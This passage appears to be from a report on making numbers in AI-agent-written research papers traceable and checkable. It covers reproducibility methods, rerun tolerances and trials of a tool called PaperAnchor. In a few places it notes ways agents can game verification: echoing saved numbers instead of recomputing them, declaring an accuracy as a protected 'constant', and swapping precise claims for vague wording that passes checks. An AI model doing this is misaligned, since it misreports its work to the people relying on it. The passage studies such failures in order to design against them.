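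Pinning deals with upgrades by having the author list the exact version of every package, so that anyone who reruns the code installs those versions. This works only if the list is complete and the versions are still available. Pimentel and colleagues found package lists for 118,483 of the notebooks they studied, but installation failed for 63% of these. One of the *Nature* notebooks failed because it needed a package version that Kashiwa and colleagues could no longer download.

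A container avoids that problem by storing the packages themselves, along with most of the operating system, in a single file. Saraiva and colleagues promise "bit-for-bit identical results on any system" from the container version of their tool. But their own paper prints the latest arXiv total and the date of the build, so its results would differ between builds. To keep the total fixed, they would have to use a saved copy of the counts.

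### Checksums and stale caches

The fingerprint that K-Dense BYOK stores for each file is a checksum. SciTeX Clew's *Concepts* describes a tool that records checksums for the input and output files of every analysis. The tool can verify a result by recomputing the checksums and comparing them with the record, which takes milliseconds, or by rerunning the script in an isolated environment. Matching checksums show that the files haven't changed since the original run, but only the rerun tests whether the code still produces them.

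Document builders such as Rxiv-Maker also save results in a cache and use checksums to decide which ones they can reuse. A cached result goes out of date if it depends on something that the checksum doesn't cover and that thing changes. For example, if an upgrade to a statistics package fixes a bug in how it calculates an interval, the script and data stay the same, so Rxiv-Maker would apparently put the old, incorrect figure in the new document.

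*From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) proposes that systems for AI agents record which results depend on which inputs, so that a change to one input invalidates every result that depends on it. For a reported number, the inputs should include package versions, settings and seeds as well as code and data. Since it is easy to forget an input, an agent's final report should also be built once with an empty cache.

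Saved results can be out of date even without a cache. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) examined ten tables in software papers, none of which any automated method could reproduce. Five of the tables were based on saved results, and running the code again gave different ones. The agents kept trying to reproduce the saved values until they ran out of steps. They needed a way to report that the saved and new results differed.

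### When a saved output is better evidence

Nobody can rerun last year's measurement of a coating's hardness, and a new measurement may use a different sample. The instrument's original file, if unaltered, is the best evidence for the reported value. The same is true of a saved copy of a website that has since changed, or a saved answer from a commercial AI model that its developer has withdrawn.

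Long training runs are a similar case, because few readers can repeat them. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) comes with 41 notebooks, 37 of which contain their outputs, so readers can check the results without a graphics card. The other four ran training jobs that lasted longer than the notebook sessions, so they come with complete result files and logs instead.

The better kind of evidence also depends on the claim. "The classifier got 81.6% on 3 March" describes one event, so a log of it is stronger evidence than a new run that gets 82.0%. "This method reaches about 82%" is a claim about what usually happens, so several new runs would be more convincing than one log.

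A report can combine the two. The system could train the classifier once and save its predictions, with their checksum and the command that produced them. Each build would then recalculate the accuracy from those predictions, which takes less than a second and gives an exact answer.

If another agent reruns the notebook, it should not see the saved outputs or the numbers in the report. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tested whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, lists "echoed a shipped number" as a type of failure.

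### How close is close enough?

A rerun often gives nearly the same number, and the right margin depends on what someone reran:

| What someone reruns | Why the result may differ | A reasonable test |
|---|---|---|
| A count over saved predictions | It shouldn't | Exactly the same value |
| A long calculation on another computer | Rounding during the calculation | A small margin relative to the value |
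| Training with a new seed | Chance | The old result is within the range of several new ones |
| A query to a live website | New data | Repeat the query on a saved copy |

It is best to compare values before rounding them. Results of 6.4499 and 6.4501 are practically the same, but one prints as 6.4 and the other as 6.5. If only the printed value is available, the new result should be rounded to the same number of digits, as Kohler and colleagues did before they calculated percentage differences. A limit on the percentage difference can raise false alarms when the values are near zero.

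A small difference can also have a cause worth finding. When Trisovic and colleagues compared some of the R outputs with the originals, one log matched except for a few decimal digits. The program had printed a warning that a package wasn't available for that version of R, which may have caused the difference.

Hossain and Koop (2025), in *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks*, score how closely each rerun output matches the original from 0 to 1, instead of calling it the same or different. For a decimal number, they accept a difference of up to one billionth. But they compare printed text by its characters, so text that reports a different result can still score as nearly identical. With the usual settings for their formula, "accuracy: 81.6" and "accuracy: 61.8" score 0.99.

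The Kaggle study ran notebooks up to ten times and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from the original by more than random variation would explain. Under this test, a notebook passes more easily if its scores vary more. With ten runs and the usual 5% threshold, a notebook whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points can be 2.1 points off on average and still count as reproduced, compared with 0.07 points if the standard deviation is 0.1. A safer approach would also set a maximum difference before the rerun, such as one point for a classifier that beats the baseline by 6.4 points.

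## What does the design cost in flexibility and effort?

Writing a recipe for a number takes an agent more work than typing the number. Nguyen and Bagci measured this extra work in the trial where Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised 24 papers containing planted errors. They counted the numbers the agent added to each paper and the turns it took, where a turn is one step in which the model replies or calls a tool.

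| Arrangement | Turns per paper | New numbers per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and check offered in the prompt | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| No check | 7.1 | 30.6 |
| Generate mode | 7.8 | 12.8 |
| Message after each edit | 8.7 | 13.4 |
| Audit of the finished paper | 14.0, plus 18.6 by the auditor | 38.9 |
| Random refusals | 16.5 | 12.1 |
| Gate | 19.9 | 12.6 |

Generate mode added less than one turn per paper, messages added fewer than two, and the gate nearly tripled the number of turns. Random refusals, which checked nothing, added almost as many turns as the gate, so most of the gate's extra turns probably came from redoing refused edits.

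The turn counts understate the effort of writing recipes, because agents that had to write them added fewer than half as many numbers. Agents took about 0.2 turns per new number with no check, 0.6 in generate mode or with messages, and 1.6 with the gate. These figures are rough, because agents also spent turns rewriting text and fixing the planted errors, and one turn can be a single command or a page of recipes.

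Other models worked more slowly under the arrangement that sent messages than under the one that only offered the check. Haiku 5.5 went from 38 turns per paper to 46, and Opus 5.5 from 34 to 47. One Haiku session ran past the one-hour limit, and Nguyen and Bagci had to restart it.

The check takes little compute because it doesn't call a language model. Rerunning every recipe took under a second on five of the eight papers timed, about a second on a sixth, and about 10 and 80 seconds on the other two, whose recipes reread large result files. PaperAnchor reruns all the recipes after each change to the paper, so an agent that made five edits to the slowest paper would wait almost seven minutes. A script could condense the large files before the session, but then the recipes would depend on that script being right.

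### Fewer numbers

AI reviewers in the trial asked for new analyses. In response, agents working without the rules about recipes added about 31 new numbers per paper, while agents working with them added 10 to 13. The drop was just as large when the rules were only in the prompt and no program enforced them, so the program's refusals and messages didn't cause it.

Nguyen and Bagci consider this "the right trade" for a results section. If 4% of typed numbers are wrong, as in their audit, 31 new numbers would contain 1.2 errors on average before any check, and 13 would contain 0.5. Readers also have less to verify. A fresh AI review gave the papers about 27 points out of 100 either way, but this is weak evidence because these scores respond so little to a paper's numbers.

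But the agent may leave out a number readers need, such as a confidence interval or the result for a subgroup. It might also skip whatever is hardest to compute, or write "most" where it would otherwise have typed 62%. The trial counted numbers and didn't assess which analyses were missing, so it is hard to say how much the papers left out.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues saw a milder version of the same effect. They had GPT-3.5 write obituaries of famous scientists from structured data, then had a model answer questions about each scientist using only the obituary. With two worked examples in the prompt, the model found no answer to 6.8% of the questions when the obituary used references and to 5.5% when it was ordinary text. They suggest that references make text more precise but less complete.

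The drop may also be specific to Sonnet. In the smaller test with Opus, the agent added more than a hundred numbers per paper under the same rules.

### Values from outside the project

Some numbers have no data behind them in the project's files. Blanking them can leave gaps in the paper, as it did in the SAGE papers by Ma and colleagues. It is better to give each kind of number its own rule, even though some of the rules are weaker than a recipe.

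A value quoted from another paper is the most common case. Some of the numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues couldn't find in agents' files were quotations from earlier literature. A workable rule is to keep a source record for each one. Suppose that the report compares the classifier with a published method:

```
"published_acc": {
    "value":  72.3,
    "unit":   "%",
    "source": "main results table, third row",
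    "copy":   "sources/published_method.pdf",
    "sha256": "9f2c..."
}
```

A recipe can then read the value from this file, and the report gives the same figure everywhere. The checksum in the last line shows whether anyone has replaced the saved copy.

The weakness is that someone still typed 72.3 into the record. A program can search the saved paper for "72.3", which would catch most typing errors but miss a value copied from the wrong row. PaperAnchor also requires data files to exist before the writing session, so an agent that finds a useful paper during a session would have to wait until the next one to cite its results.

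The record can also include warnings. *Animarium* (2026), a technical report on a project that uses census data and other public statistics, describes a registry that stores checksums of large outside files and lists what each source should not be used for. It has 60 standard tags for unsuitable uses and 61 for suitable ones. In the running example, a tag such as "different test set" would be a warning not to subtract 72.3 from 81.6 and call the difference a gain.

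An instrument reading that a person enters by hand needs a similar record, with the instrument, the time, the unit and the person's name. If the instrument saves a file, the recipe should read the file instead, because in Penkov and Shen's laboratory typed values sometimes differed from those in the files. If there is no file, two people can enter the reading separately and a program can compare the entries. A photograph of the display also helps. Without these precautions, every build will repeat any typing error.

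Sometimes the only source for a number is a graph in someone else's paper. The author can mark the axes and the data point on a saved image, store the pixel positions, and let a recipe convert them into a value. If the axis runs from 0 to 100% over 400 pixels, each pixel is a quarter of a percentage point, so a two-pixel error changes the result by half a point. The report should print "about 72%, read from the graph" and leave out the decimals. Rerunning the recipe repeats the conversion but doesn't check whether the author marked the right curve.

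### Settings and small counts

Papers often report settings, such as the number of training rounds, the threshold for a test and the size of a model, and these can be wrong. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, one agent's paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repeated runs when the agent had done nine.

PaperAnchor lets recipes read configuration files and scripts, so an agent can reference a setting instead of typing it. But a configuration file records only the requested settings, which can differ from what happened, for example when a run stops early. The script should therefore log what it did, and the report should take the number from that log.

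A convention such as the 95% in "95% confidence interval" can be a declared constant, with a name and a value in a protected file:

```
confidence = 95
```

The recipe that computes the interval and the sentence that reports it should both use this constant, so that if someone changes it to 90, the interval and its label change together. But an agent that can edit the file could declare an accuracy as a "constant", so a person should approve additions.

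Small counts are harder to handle because there are so many of them. PaperAnchor exempts most whole numbers below 10, which would include the nine runs in the example above. A narrower rule would exempt only counts of things in the document itself, such as "two tables", and require a reference for counts of runs, datasets and participants. This is more work, and a program can't always tell the two kinds of count apart. A system could compromise by exempting small numbers everywhere except in the abstract and the results.

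### Estimates, words and comparisons

When an estimate is a rounded version of a known value, the tolerance rule in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* covers it, ideally with a margin set by whoever publishes the data. For example, a drug dose might have to match exactly, while a news article could use approximate figures.

The margin has to be small. A 5% margin would allow "about 80%" for the classifier's 81.6% accuracy, but it would also allow "about 85%", which makes the classifier sound considerably better.

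Some estimates aren't based on a measured value, such as "labelling the items took roughly 30 hours". The agent could mark this as an estimate and record who made it and how. The marker should be visible, because a hidden one would let an agent label any unsupported number as an estimate without readers knowing.

A program can check numbers written as words the same way it checks digits if it first converts them, for example "twelve" to 12. But "one" is often a pronoun, and "second" can be a position or a unit of time, so the program would raise false alarms. It may be easier to require digits for all results.

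Comparisons need a test, like those in Dietrich's dataref package. To keep the agent from choosing convenient limits, the system could fix them in advance:

```
"doubled"            new / old is between 1.9 and 2.1
"a quarter fewer"    the fall is between 22% and 28%
"most"               the share is above 50%
```

A list like this will sometimes stop the build over wording that no reader would mind, such as "doubled" for a ratio of 1.88. It also won't cover every phrase. An agent can replace "doubled" with "rose sharply", which passes because it is so vague.

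### Fixed pipelines

A system can make numbers easier to trace by restricting how the agent works. Data-to-paper, by Ifargan and colleagues, takes every project through 17 steps, from exploring the data to writing the paper section by section. Each step is a separate conversation in which the model receives only selected results from earlier steps. This lets the software label every number before the model writes about it.

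Data-to-paper is severely restricted. It only does research that tests a hypothesis, produces text and tables but no figures, and can't pursue follow-up questions. Suppose writing up the classifier's results raises the question of whether the whole gain comes from one category of items. If the earlier analysis didn't include that breakdown, the model can't go back and run it. It can leave the question out or write the "[unknown]" placeholder, which ends the run.

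People also had to prepare the projects carefully. Ifargan and colleagues wrote the descriptions of the data and the research goals by trial and error, using pilot runs to find unclear wording. Less explicit descriptions led to more errors in the analysis. The team also removed irrelevant columns from one dataset because the exploration step sometimes produced more output than the model could read.

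Much of this reflects the models of the time, which needed close guidance. Traceable numbers don't require such a rigid process. AutoResearchClaw, by Liu and colleagues, has even more stages, but it can revise an experiment or return to the choice of hypothesis when the results are poor. An agent that uses PaperAnchor can run a new analysis in the middle of a paragraph, as long as it saves the code.

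Agents often don't save the code they run, so saving it is an extra step. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) examined 1.36 million lines of code that one developer's agents wrote over eight months. About 26% of the lines were in programs that the agents ran once and never saved. If every reported number needed a recipe, an agent would have to turn some of these programs into code that someone else can read and rerun, though it could still discard the rest.

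### Co-authors who edit by hand

A co-author who opens the source of a paper in generate mode will see \val[1]{gain} instead of 6.4. To change how the gain is calculated, they have to edit a Python function in another file. If they type 6.5 over the reference, the number loses its connection to the data. In PaperAnchor's ordinary mode, they can read the numbers in the source, with a tag after each one.

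PaperAnchor can apply the same check to people's edits. When someone tries to save a new version of the paper in Git, a system that tracks changes to files, a hook reruns the recipes for all tagged numbers and rejects the version if any of them fail. This can annoy a co-author who only wants to fix a comma, since they may have to wait 80 seconds and then find that a number they never touched is blocking them. The hook also fails if the paper lacks a sentence citing PaperAnchor, a requirement Nguyen and Bagci added after their experiments.

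The hook doesn't check numbers without tags, so the same co-author could add a new result from memory and save it. Git users can also skip such hooks with a single option. A second check on a shared server would be harder to avoid.

A sensible arrangement is to let co-authors who don't write code type a number and mark it as unchecked. The agent can then write the recipe for that number and ask about any difference between the recipe's result and what was typed. This keeps the paper easy to edit, but somebody has to make sure no unchecked numbers remain at the end.

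Asking people to approve every step is probably not worth the effort. Liu and colleagues compared different amounts of human involvement in AutoResearchClaw on ten topics. Papers averaged 5.2 out of 10 when a person had to approve all 23 stages, and 7.3 when the person contributed at six important decisions. The six-decision approach didn't produce a valid paper on two of the ten topics, but its papers still scored higher on the topics where both approaches worked. By the same logic, a co-author's time is better spent checking whether a recipe measures the right thing than confirming its digits, which software can do.

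### Generating numbers or checking them

Designers of these systems disagree about whether the agent should type results. In Sweave, Quarto and PaperAnchor's generate mode, software generates every number from saved code. PaperAnchor's default is to let the agent write freely and recompute each number after every edit.

Generating numbers rules out typing and rounding errors, and the paper updates without another writing session when the data changes. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) supports this approach with its general advice that quantitative results should depend as little as possible on the output of any particular language model, because such output varies.

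Part of the argument for checking is practical, since the text stays readable, co-authors can edit it, and the method works on a paper that already exists. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026), written with substantial help from Claude, comes with a program that compares every number in the paper with the experiment logs. Anyone with the logs can rerun it, regardless of how the numbers got into the text.

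Checking also keeps the typed number, which can expose a faulty recipe when the two values disagree.

In the trial, both approaches removed all 138 planted errors. Generate mode took about one turn less per paper, which is too small a difference to show which approach is better. The test was also easy for both, because every planted error was in a number with a correct recipe.

The audit of 300 numbers from agents' drafts is more informative because it included faulty recipes. The two model auditors agreed on 206 results, 13 of which the agents had typed incorrectly. If software had printed the recipes' values instead, at least 9 would have been wrong. The agents had typed eight of these correctly, but the recipes calculated the wrong quantity; the other was an error that the recipe repeated. In this sample, where the agents wrote the recipes only after finishing the drafts, generating the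 numbers would have replaced most of the typing errors with errors in the code.

An agent could combine the two approaches by typing each number first, comparing it with the recipe's output, and replacing the digits with a reference if the two match. The comparison would expose some faulty recipes, and later builds would still update the paper. Nguyen and Bagci tested the two modes only separately, so the benefit of combining them is a guess. The extra work would be small because the agent has to write the recipe in either case.
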